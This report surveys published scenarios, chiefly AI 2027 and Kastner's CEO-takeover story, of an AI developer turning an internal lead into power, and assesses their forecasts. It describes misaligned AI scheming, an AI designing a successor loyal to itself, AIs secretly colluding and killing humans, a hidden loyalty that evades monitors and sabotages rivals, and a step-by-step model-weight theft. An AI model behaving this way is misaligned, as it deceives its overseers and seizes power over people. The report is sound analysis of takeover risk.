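# How published AI scenarios depict a developer converting an internal lead into power

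## The scenarios and what they try to show

Since 2017, several researchers and forecasters have published scenarios in which one company builds AI systems far better than anyone else's and keeps the best of them in-house. Some are short stories, one is a book-length essay, and a few are policy reports without characters. All of them concern what such a company could do with its AI before others catch up. The outcomes vary widely. In one story, a secretive research team ends up running a de facto world government. In another, the AI systems escape their makers' control and kill nearly everyone.

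*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, starts from the expectation that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. A developer's use of an AI system inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the system, is usually called internal deployment. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, leading developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, and outsiders have little oversight of it.

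### Having a lead and having power

A developer's internal lead is the gap between the best AI system it has internally and the best system available to anyone else. Writers usually measure it as the number of months the nearest rival would need to catch up. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the rivals of its fictional company, OpenBrain, three to nine months behind.

The secrecy period, the time between a developer having a capability and an outsider learning of it, also depends on who the outsider is. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies and a few dozen American officials know the full abilities of a model called Agent-2 while OpenBrain is still training it. The public first hears of a later model, Agent-4, from a leak to the New York Times.

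A company that has a long lead and keeps it secret still has only software and the computers to run it. Other people control the electricity, the chip factories, the courts and the army. To turn its lead into power over others, the company needs a channel, which may be economic (selling what nobody else can make), political (swaying voters or advising officials) or military.

A developer's lead and its power can move in opposite directions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up its technical lead to build a safer model but gains power, because the President arranges for its American rivals to sell it most of their computing power. Its share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. In the other ending, the lead over China grows from two months to three, but the company loses control of its own AI.

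The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for a lead so large that nobody could block its holder in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a position of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete domination of the world, and treated whether the holder would use it as a separate question. Much of the disagreement between the scenarios is about whether a lead of a few months can amount to such an advantage, and how soon. Even in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that is about to take over holds back from an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still switch it off.

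### The main texts

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the oldest of these stories, which Nautilus also published as *The Last Invention of Man*. A group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus whose one great skill is programming better AI. Over a weekend it redesigns itself many times. The team uses it to earn money from small online tasks, then animated series, then inventions sold through shell companies. The team also uses free news channels and online courses to win the public's trust and shift its politics. An alliance of companies that the team secretly controls gradually takes over the work of governments. Prometheus obeys throughout, and Tegmark ends the story without revealing what the team intends to do with the planet.

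The main actor in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a country rather than a company. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on the control of future AI systems, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage. He expects the American government to start its own project by 2027 or 2028 and take over the lead that the companies have built up. He hopes the free world will stay ahead of China and avoid destroying itself on the way.

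*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a developer called OpenBrain automates its own research, and each model helps to build the next. One of them, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals OpenBrain did not intend. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive signs of this, and a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to continue using the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote an ending for each decision. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. The American and Chinese AI systems then strike a secret bargain, and the system that jointly replaces them kills almost all humans in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing.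 OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can read, and a committee of executives and officials, including the President, comes to control an obedient superintelligence.

Neither ending leaves one person in charge. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, October 2025), set in the same fictional world, depicts how that could happen. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he has an unmonitored AI assistant plant a secret loyalty in the company's models, a hidden disposition to serve him while they appear to serve everyone. Government oversight arrives a few months too late. The loyal AI spreads through the economy, the administration and the army, where it quietly promotes him and sabotages his rivals. He ends up holding the real power, with the President as a figurehead.

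Kastner drew heavily on a report by the research organisation Forethought on AI-enabled coups. In such a coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power, relying on AI in place of human cooperation. Forethought's report and Apollo Research's primer examine the conditions under which events like those in the stories could happen, and what might prevent them, rather than following a single plot.

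In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), no developer is able to convert a lead into dominance. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade in which the technology's power is, among other things, spread widely. Axios' *First look* (2026), reporting on the proposal, lists the concentration of AI power in countries and companies among the dangers that a slower pace would reduce. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would advance together. The scenario is best read as the group's response to its earlier ones.

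The table leaves out *Plan A* and the two reports without a plot.

| Scenario | Main channel | Who does not know | What the state does | Who ends with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team, in Nautilus | Economic, then political through news and education | Everyone outside the team, including its companies' own employees | Shrinks as companies take over its services | The Omega Team |
| Aschenbrenner | Military and economic | The wider public, which has not grasped what is coming | Starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 | The United States and its allies, if they stay ahead |
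| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Political advice, then industry and weapons | At first the public and allies; later every human, about the AI's real goals | Joins the company's oversight committee, then gives the AI more and more autonomy | Misaligned AI systems |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | State backing, then industry and weapons | The public, about who controls the AI | Merges rival projects into OpenBrain and shares control | A committee of executives and officials, at least at first |
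| Kastner | Political, through advice and control of information | Everyone except the chief executive | Imposes oversight too late, then removes his competitors | The chief executive |

### Forecasts, warnings and pathways

These texts make different kinds of claim and shouldn't all be held to one standard. *AI 2027* is explicitly a forecast, and its authors say they endorse neither ending as a plan. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and discarded whole drafts along the way. They also say where the forecast becomes less certain. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the scenario's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The authors call that pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.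 Past that point, they write, forecasting is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Nearly everything in *AI 2027* about turning a lead into power happens in late 2027 or later, so the part of the forecast most relevant to this report has the least evidence behind it. Even if the early chapters prove accurate, that would be little evidence that the later ones are right.

Aschenbrenner mixes forecast with warning. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quoted his prediction that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months because they had not built sufficient barriers around the research. Such a prediction is partly a plea for better security, and it would have served its purpose if the laboratories had listened and prevented the leaks. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reviewed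 the essay's dated claims and found it more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Looser export controls and commercial deals, for instance, do not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner expected. This is only one assessor's reading, but it should worry anyone who relies on a scenario for its political predictions, because the government's reaction determines who wins in most of these scenarios.

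*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the harsher criticism that the essay, while pretending only to describe a dangerous rivalry, makes that rivalry more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national security. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis, and called for close scrutiny of his assumptions. A financial interest does not make an argument wrong. The point about self-fulfilling forecasts seems to me harder to dismiss, since officials are among the intended readers.

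Kastner's story makes a weaker claim, that the head of an AI company could take power if certain assumptions hold. He lists those assumptions before the plot begins, leaves readers to judge how likely it is that such a person would want to rule, and borrows the dates of *AI 2027* only to make the story concrete. Forethought and Apollo Research also describe possible pathways, but not as stories. Tegmark claims even less for his Omega story, and closes by asking whether anything remotely like it could occur and whether the reader would want it to. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sets out five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can check which policies work in all of them.

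### What a story can be evidence of

A scenario's author chooses its events, including whether warning signs are noticed, so even a detailed scenario is not an observation. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's scheming comes to light, but a note beside the passage concedes that it could very plausibly have gone unnoticed. Whether humans go extinct or flourish depends on whether two committee members change their votes, and we can't learn from the text how two real officials would vote. The two endings also don't have equal standing as forecasts. The race ending is the one its authors found most plausible, while the other, written afterwards, is the most likely way they found for humans to stay in control from the same branching point.

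A detailed scenario can test whether a vague claim holds up. "A company could use AI to take over" can sound plausible or absurd because it leaves out the details. Gaps become visible once a writer has to name who grants the access, which monitors fail and why the army accepts the software. Kastner points to one in his own scenario. He assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, but also that nobody can reliably check what goals the systems have, so it is unclear how the developers would know they had succeeded. Both assumptions may hold, but Kastner admits the tension and continues without resolving it.

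Detail also lets critics object to specific steps in a scenario. One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted, with low confidence, that covert manipulation by a loyal AI could raise the odds of the chief executive becoming dictator by more than a factor of ten. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 without the AI's help, they would rise to 1 to 100 at most. This objection concerns only the step from persuasion to rule, and evidence about how far media can shift politics would help assess it.

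### The conjunction problem

Each step that an author adds to a scenario can only lower its probability, because the scenario happens only if every step does. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out the details is valuable even when the particular version is unlikely.

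Kastner's plot breaks down into roughly six steps:

1. One company gains a commanding lead.
2. Its methods for giving AI systems the intended goals work in time.
3. Nobody can reliably check what those goals are.
4. The chief executive decides to take over.
5. The secret loyalty passes undetected from each model to the next.
6. The government and the army come to depend on the AI.

Suppose each of the six steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the whole story is more likely false than true even though each step looks likely. For some steps, 80% is generous. Kastner himself thinks the second step might very well fail. If the second and fourth steps each have a 50% chance instead, the chance of the whole path drops to about 10%.

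The phrase "given that the earlier ones have happened" matters quite a bit here. If the monitors have already missed the secret loyalty once, later audits by the same people with the same tools will probably miss it too, so the fifth step should get a higher probability than it would on its own. People who multiply without this adjustment get answers that are too low. Splitting an event into enough steps can also make it look improbable. Twenty steps at 90% each multiply to 12%.

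A better reply to the objection is that a takeover doesn't require this exact path. When Kastner reposted *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on a discussion forum, he called it one of a few plausible stories that seemed about equally likely to him. The plotter could be a head of state or a small group. The AI's loyalty could be partly open, written into the document that sets out how it should behave. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves. The AI Futures Project team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over first, and thought it higher with cabals included. The team guessed these figures for all the paths together rather than multiplying the probabilities of individual steps.

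Counting the whole family of routes, rather than just one, raises the overall chance of success. If each of the six steps still has an 80% chance, a single route has about a 26% chance of succeeding. Suppose a second route could replace the last three steps, with the same chance of success and independent of the first. There is a 51% chance that the three shared steps all happen. If they do, each route has a 51% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one does is 76%. The overall chance is then about 39%, and a third such route would raise it to 45%. The real gain is probably smaller, because whatever defeats one route, such as an alert government, is likely to defeat the others.

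Adding more routes cannot raise the total above 51%, because they all still need the first three steps. Only a route that skips one of these steps can raise that limit. For example, a group that keeps the best AI to itself needs no hidden loyalty, so it can skip the third step, which would raise the limit to 64%. The first step is much harder to avoid. Kastner concedes that if several developers stay nearly level with one another, any one group will find it harder to act alone against government and civil society.

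## How automated research widens the lead

In most of these scenarios, a company gets its commanding lead by having AI systems do AI research. It trains a model good at writing code and running experiments, puts thousands of copies to work on the company's research, and uses what they find to train a better model, which takes over the research. If each round goes faster than the last, a company that automates its research a few months before its rivals could be years ahead of them in capability by the time they do the same.

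Forecasters call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion when better software drives it without matching growth in hardware. Software here means the algorithms and training data that turn computing power into capable AI. A company can use an improved algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production, so rounds of software improvement can be much faster. Tegmark's Prometheus completes several rounds in a weekend. In the later scenarios the process takes months, and they include arguments for that figure.

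### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and colleagues track the loop with a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than its human researchers would alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, so it is much lower than the speed-up in coding or thinking. It excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of current AI progress, so a company with a multiplier of 10 improves its AI only about five times as fast overall.

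| Date in *AI 2027* | OpenBrain's best model | What the model contributes | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code quickly but needs close management | 1.5, later 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top research engineers; chooses experiments like a weaker company scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | Does most of the research, with human direction | 10 |
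| August 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | Dominates the research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Is a better AI researcher than any human | 50 |

Research speeds up by much less than the size of the AI workforce would suggest. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of research, because once code takes almost no effort to write, the researchers spend their time waiting for experiments and deciding which to run next. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Each week feels like about a year to them, and they make roughly a year of algorithmic progress in that time.

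### What a lag of a few months is worth

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, L months behind. The rival now stands where the leader stood L months ago, so the gap between them equals whatever progress the leader has made since. If m(t) is the leader's multiplier at time t, then

gap = ∫ m(s) ds, taken from t − L to t.

The gap can be measured in ordinary months, where one ordinary month is the algorithmic progress that human researchers alone would make in a month. Without AI help, a three-month lag is a gap of three ordinary months. If AI has made the leader's algorithmic progress 10 times faster for the last three months, the same three-month lag is a gap of 30 ordinary months, or two and a half years. Computing power still grows at its normal rate for both companies, so when it is counted as well, the gap is closer to 15 months of ordinary overall progress.

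The rival does not have to follow the leader's path. The next table starts with two companies three months apart, both working at ordinary speed. The leader's multiplier then jumps to 10 and stays there. The table shows where both companies stand six months later.

| What the rival does | Gap in ordinary months | Calendar lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a multiplier of 10 three months after the leader | 30 | 3 |
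| Reaches it after only one month | 12 | 1.2 |
| Stalls at ordinary speed | 57 | 5.7 |
| Steals the leader's model after three months, then works at half the leader's pace | 15 | 1.5 |

The follower loses ground while only the leader has the faster researchers. In the top row, the gap grows from 3 to 30 during those three months, then stops growing because both companies are equally fast. It would widen again only if the leader's multiplier kept rising. Theft closes the gap briefly, but a thief with fewer computers falls behind again. In the bottom row, the gap is back to 30 after another three months.

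In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February, and by August its leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain. AI multiplies the speed of DeepCent's algorithmic progress by 10 and OpenBrain's by 25. OpenBrain had reached 10 in June, which is consistent with the two-month gap. If its multiplier rose smoothly from 10 to 25 over those two months, they equal about 33 months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary rate. Two months at Agent-4's multiplier of 50 would equal more than eight years.

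Such a gap cannot grow forever. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that the multiplier is a relative speed, and that research still runs into diminishing returns and physical limits. In their illustration, human researchers would exhaust a line of improvement after five to ten more years, while AI systems with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. A rival three months behind would reach the same limit about three months after the leader. On these assumptions, the gap can grow no larger than the remaining room for improvement, and it lasts about as long as the original calendar lag. A company that wanted to turn its lead into power would have about three months to use it, unless it could hold the rival back or its AI opened up a new line of research.

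### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the table's later rows in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. They use four milestones to divide the path to superintelligence into stages. For each stage, they estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of hardware, then how much the AI systems available at its start and end would speed up the work. They combine the two estimates in a simulation.

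| Milestone | Multiplier on arrival | Time to the next milestone, humans only | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's job, faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
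| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

The step from the second milestone to the third would take 19 years of human research. If the multiplier stayed at 25, that work would take about nine months. But the multiplier rises tenfold along the way, which cuts the total to 0.3 years, or about four months. The median time for the whole path from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year.

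Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up research by a factor of 5. Coding becomes perhaps a hundred times faster, but experiments take as long as before. A company could respond by putting all its computing power behind one urgent project at a time, which they think would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It could also replace large experiments with small ones (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2) and learn more from each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They also allow for the risk that thousands of copies of one model share the same blind spots, which would reduce these gains. Multiplying everything gives 5.8, which they round down to 5.

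The same method gives 417 for a superhuman researcher. The forecast rejects this as too high and settles on 25, because two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other inputs include a Twitter poll, a Slack poll of six safety researchers and interviews with five people from leading AI companies. Because the method that gave 417 overshoots so badly, its result for the previous milestone is also somewhat suspect, and the forecast lists this among the reasons why the figure of 5 for that milestone might be too high.

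Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% range for the 19-year stretch runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. "About a year" is therefore the middle of a very wide distribution, and readers planning around the scenario should probably give more weight to how wide the range is than to that middle estimate.

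Aschenbrenner reaches a similar speed with a simpler argument. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he starts from a trend in which better algorithms make AI about three times as efficient each year. This is half an order of magnitude, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. He then estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, where a leading laboratory has a few hundred. With roughly a million times the research effort, he argues, a company could surely make those ten years of progress in one. He compares the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AI that already matches expert researchers.

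Aschenbrenner's argument is somewhat stronger because it needs only a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in research effort. He could be wrong about the number of copies by a factor of a thousand without much harm to his conclusion. The conclusion would be weaker if some other input stayed scarce however many researchers there were.

### Does each improvement bring the next one sooner?

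A one-time jump in speed is enough to widen a lead. For an intelligence explosion, research also has to keep accelerating even as the easiest discoveries run out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, reduce the question of whether this will happen to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is the relevant input because today's software builds on all the work done so far.

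If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer, even with AI doing all the work. Human population growth once had an r above 1, because a larger population included more people inventing better ways to farm. The population took about 660 years to grow from 400 million to 800 million, then 140 years to double again.

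A simple model gives a feeling for how much depends on r. Let software efficiency S equal the cumulative research effort raised to the power r, and let the amount of AI labour grow in proportion to S, since better software runs more or better researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes the following times:

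| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 74 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |
| 4 | 41% shorter | 7 months |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time from six years to about a year and a half, and the available estimates are too rough to tell these two values apart. Davidson and colleagues report an r of about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for a class of problem-solving software. They also cite an overall estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and a range of 0.5 to 2 from a review that allows for limits on experiments. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about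 50%. r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears its limits.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their median forecast in *AI 2027* implies a much higher r, of about 4. They assume that it would take about ten years' worth of human research to build an AI researcher as good as the company's average researcher, and another five to build one as good as the best. So 50% more total research effort raises the research multiplier fivefold. That is about 0.6 doublings of effort for 2.3 doublings of the multiplier, a ratio of roughly 4.

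Kokotajlo and Lifland trace the disagreement to two ways of measuring progress. Davidson mostly looks at how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. They look at how much more an old algorithm would need to match a new one, and there may be no amount that is enough. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without ever playing as well as the top chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for such new capabilities, but they think that is too little. Their point seems fair, but it supports a higher r without supporting 4 in particular, and they acknowledge that such gains are harder to measure. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, since existing studies rely on flawed data and models.

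Even if r is below 1, so that progress slows after a large initial speed-up, one company could still end up years ahead of its rivals for a while. None of the gaps in the six-month table above required the leader to accelerate after the initial jump. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden treat the initial speed-up, the value of r and the distance to the limits of software as separate inputs. The value of r matters most for how far the leader gets before the rival's own automated researchers start work, and so for whether the lead could become a decisive strategic advantage.

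### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to all these figures is that research needs experiments, and automated researchers would have no more computing power to run them than human researchers would. A million extra researchers all waiting for the same computers would add very little. Aschenbrenner himself ranks limited computing power first among the possible bottlenecks.

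In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would use computing power at least ten times as well as human researchers do. They could test ideas at small scale and extrapolate, as human researchers already do; the original version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on only eight chips in a few days. They could also check every experiment for errors before running it, which colleagues at AI laboratories told him would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. They would develop better intuitions about which experiments were worth running. An intern at one laboratory told him that when he kept suggesting experiments to a senior researcher, the researcher could already predict the results. Each gain in efficiency would free computing power for more experiments.

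Aschenbrenner also reports the best counterargument he has heard, from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury asks why, if more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academic machine learning researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. This counts against Aschenbrenner's view but doesn't settle the matter, because academics lack both large computers and the laboratories' private know-how, and either could explain their small contribution.

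Kokotajlo and Lifland used polls to estimate the effect of the computing bottleneck. They guessed that a researcher with a tenth of the usual computing power would work at about 40% of the usual pace, and one with a thirtieth at about 22%. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast on the same computers has, in effect, a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, and so would work at 30 × 0.22, or about seven times, the usual pace. On this estimate, the bottleneck removes more than three quarters of the benefit but still leaves a large speed-up. However, the respondents were judging how their own work would change with ten times more or less computing power. None of them had worked at a company where labour is almost free and every project competes for the same machines.

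Some critics put the objection in terms of Amdahl's law, which limits the speed-up of a process by the share of it that cannot go faster. They argue that if a task that takes up 10% of researchers' time cannot be automated, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes the same steps in the same order. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well makes twice the progress even if each experiment takes as long as before. This is correct, but the size of the gain then depends on how much better than the best humans an AI could become at choosing experiments. Their survey suggests that the best researchers at a leading company make about three times as much progress as the median ones from this skill alone. They see no sign that the returns level off among the best researchers, but they are extrapolating when they extend this beyond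 human ability.

According to the same forecast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, take the opposite view. They think r is near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Even if r started above 1, they think it would soon fall, and the explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold. A company could still lead in that case, but not by the margins in *AI 2027*.

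If the critics are right about experiments, the lead depends more on who owns the computers. *AI 2027* already attributes much of the lead to computing power. In August 2027 DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power against OpenBrain's 20%, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give that deficit as the main reason DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, despite having stolen a model and some of the algorithms. A tighter bottleneck would shift value from clever algorithms to chips. A small team with a secret discovery, like the one Tegmark describes, would then find it harder to pull away from richer competitors, while a company that could buy or commandeer its rivals' data centres would find it easier.

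### How AI 2027's forecast has held up

The automation of research begins with a superhuman coder, which *AI 2027* dates to March 2027. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for such advances, but their median estimates were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. It suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile in speed.

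In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed attack on the forecast behind the date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines the forecast's code as well as its text. One version of the forecast extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before.

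Such a curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1. With the forecasters' central value of 4.5 months, that is 45 months. As titotal showed, the starting point makes no difference. Even an AI that could manage only nanosecond-long tasks would become a superhuman coder within those 45 months. In the same critique, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted the data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other predicted tasks of a few months.

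The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The reply agrees that many curves fit the data, but defends the accelerating one because an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. It adds that if today's AI could manage only much shorter tasks, one should also assume a slower doubling time today, which would shift the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast date still depends heavily on the present doubling time, for which the original forecast gave a range of 2.5 to 9 months. Dividing those figures by 0.1 puts the point of infinity 25 to 90 months away.

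The critic titotal also found that the forecast's equation, run backwards, implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. Yet one of the forecasters had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The *Response* attributes the mismatch to a bug in how the code raised the progress multiplier from its present value to its future one. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. This fix, along with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

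The forecasters call a correction of this size normal for a young field. That may be so, but a shift of more than two years is large compared with the leads at issue, which last months. titotal's critique covers only progress up to the superhuman coder. It does not address the separate forecast of what happens afterwards, when most of the widening takes place, but that forecast has thinner evidence behind it.

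In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. Multipliers therefore stay close to 1 for longer, and during that time a company that is six months ahead on the calendar is only a little more than six months ahead in capability. A company could be the acknowledged leader for years without gaining much over its nearest rival, then widen its lead within a few months once its AI systems can do most of the research themselves.

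## How long the lead stays secret

When a lead grows from months to years of progress within one summer, other people have little time to respond, and they cannot start until they hear about it. How long the lead stays secret therefore largely determines how much it grows before a rival speeds up, a government steps in or the public objects. Employees, competitors, foreign spies, officials and the public find out at different times, and some learn more useful things than others. A state that has copied the model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a finished model, can run the model, while someone who reads about it in a newspaper learns only that it exists.

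The table shows how long each audience takes to learn the secret and what event, if any, reveals it. In Kastner's story, the secret is the AI's loyalty to the chief executive.

| Scenario | Staff | Rival companies | Foreign intelligence | Home government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-2 (January 2027) | About 200 know at once | No date; by July they know they are behind | None: spies know at once, and China steals the weights in February | None for about 50 officials; formal briefing in February | About six months: rivals release similar models in July |
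| Same, Agent-3 (March 2027) | No date | No date | At most five months: a spy passes on the design by August | At most two months: the President has seen an early version by May | About four months: a weaker version comes out in July |
| Same, Agent-4 (September 2027) | No date | No date | None: China hears of the plans by August | No date; a joint committee hears the case against it in October | About a month: a memo leaks in October |
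| Omega Team | Employees of its companies never learn | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Aschenbrenner | None: thousands can see the key secrets | Short: people talk and change jobs | Key breakthroughs leak within 12–24 months of the 2024 essay | Until it starts its own project, by 2027 or 2028 | No date |
| Kastner, secret loyalty | Throughout his rise | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout |
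| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | Perhaps only the chief executive knows | No date | No date | Possibly until the AI is very advanced | Possibly until the AI is very advanced |

### The withheld models of *AI 2027*

OpenBrain holds little back at first. It has Agent-1 internally in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026, after several competitors have matched its previous model. It starts withholding models with Agent-2, mainly because it wants to concentrate on its own research. The reason it cites is its safety team's finding that an escaped copy of Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install itself there and avoid detection. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two more reasons in their notes. Further training is still improving the model a lot, and companies often let a few months pass between an internal result and a release anyway, partly to test for safety.

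Safety researchers had warned for years that people would struggle to keep up with AI systems able to automate AI research. The notes also point out the irony that OpenBrain uses this warning as a reason not to inform the public. Its models are best at research, so the public's idea of the frontier keeps falling further behind.

Only 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Of the employees, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment. Several of the insiders are Chinese spies, some coerced through relatives in China. In February OpenBrain voluntarily briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it and might find out anyway.

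China's leaders have been considering stealing one of OpenBrain's models since mid-2026. They think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they must either take Agent-1 or wait for something better. In February they steal Agent-2. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to copy the model's weights in fragments from about 25 servers. Each server sends out about 4% of the weights, slowly enough to avoid a spike in traffic, and the theft takes less than two hours. An AI system monitoring the network detects an odd transfer and alerts the company, but by then China has the weights.

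OpenBrain then closes many of its data centres' fast outside connections. Stealing Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, in a similar way would now take more than three months. By then, OpenBrain would already have a better model.

The company's ideas are harder to protect, because employees can pass many of them on in conversation. OpenBrain's researchers go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Because a new government contract requires security clearances within two months, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some AI safety sympathisers. It fears that the sympathisers might become whistleblowers. One spy still goes undetected and passes algorithmic secrets to Beijing until wiretaps end the leak in August.

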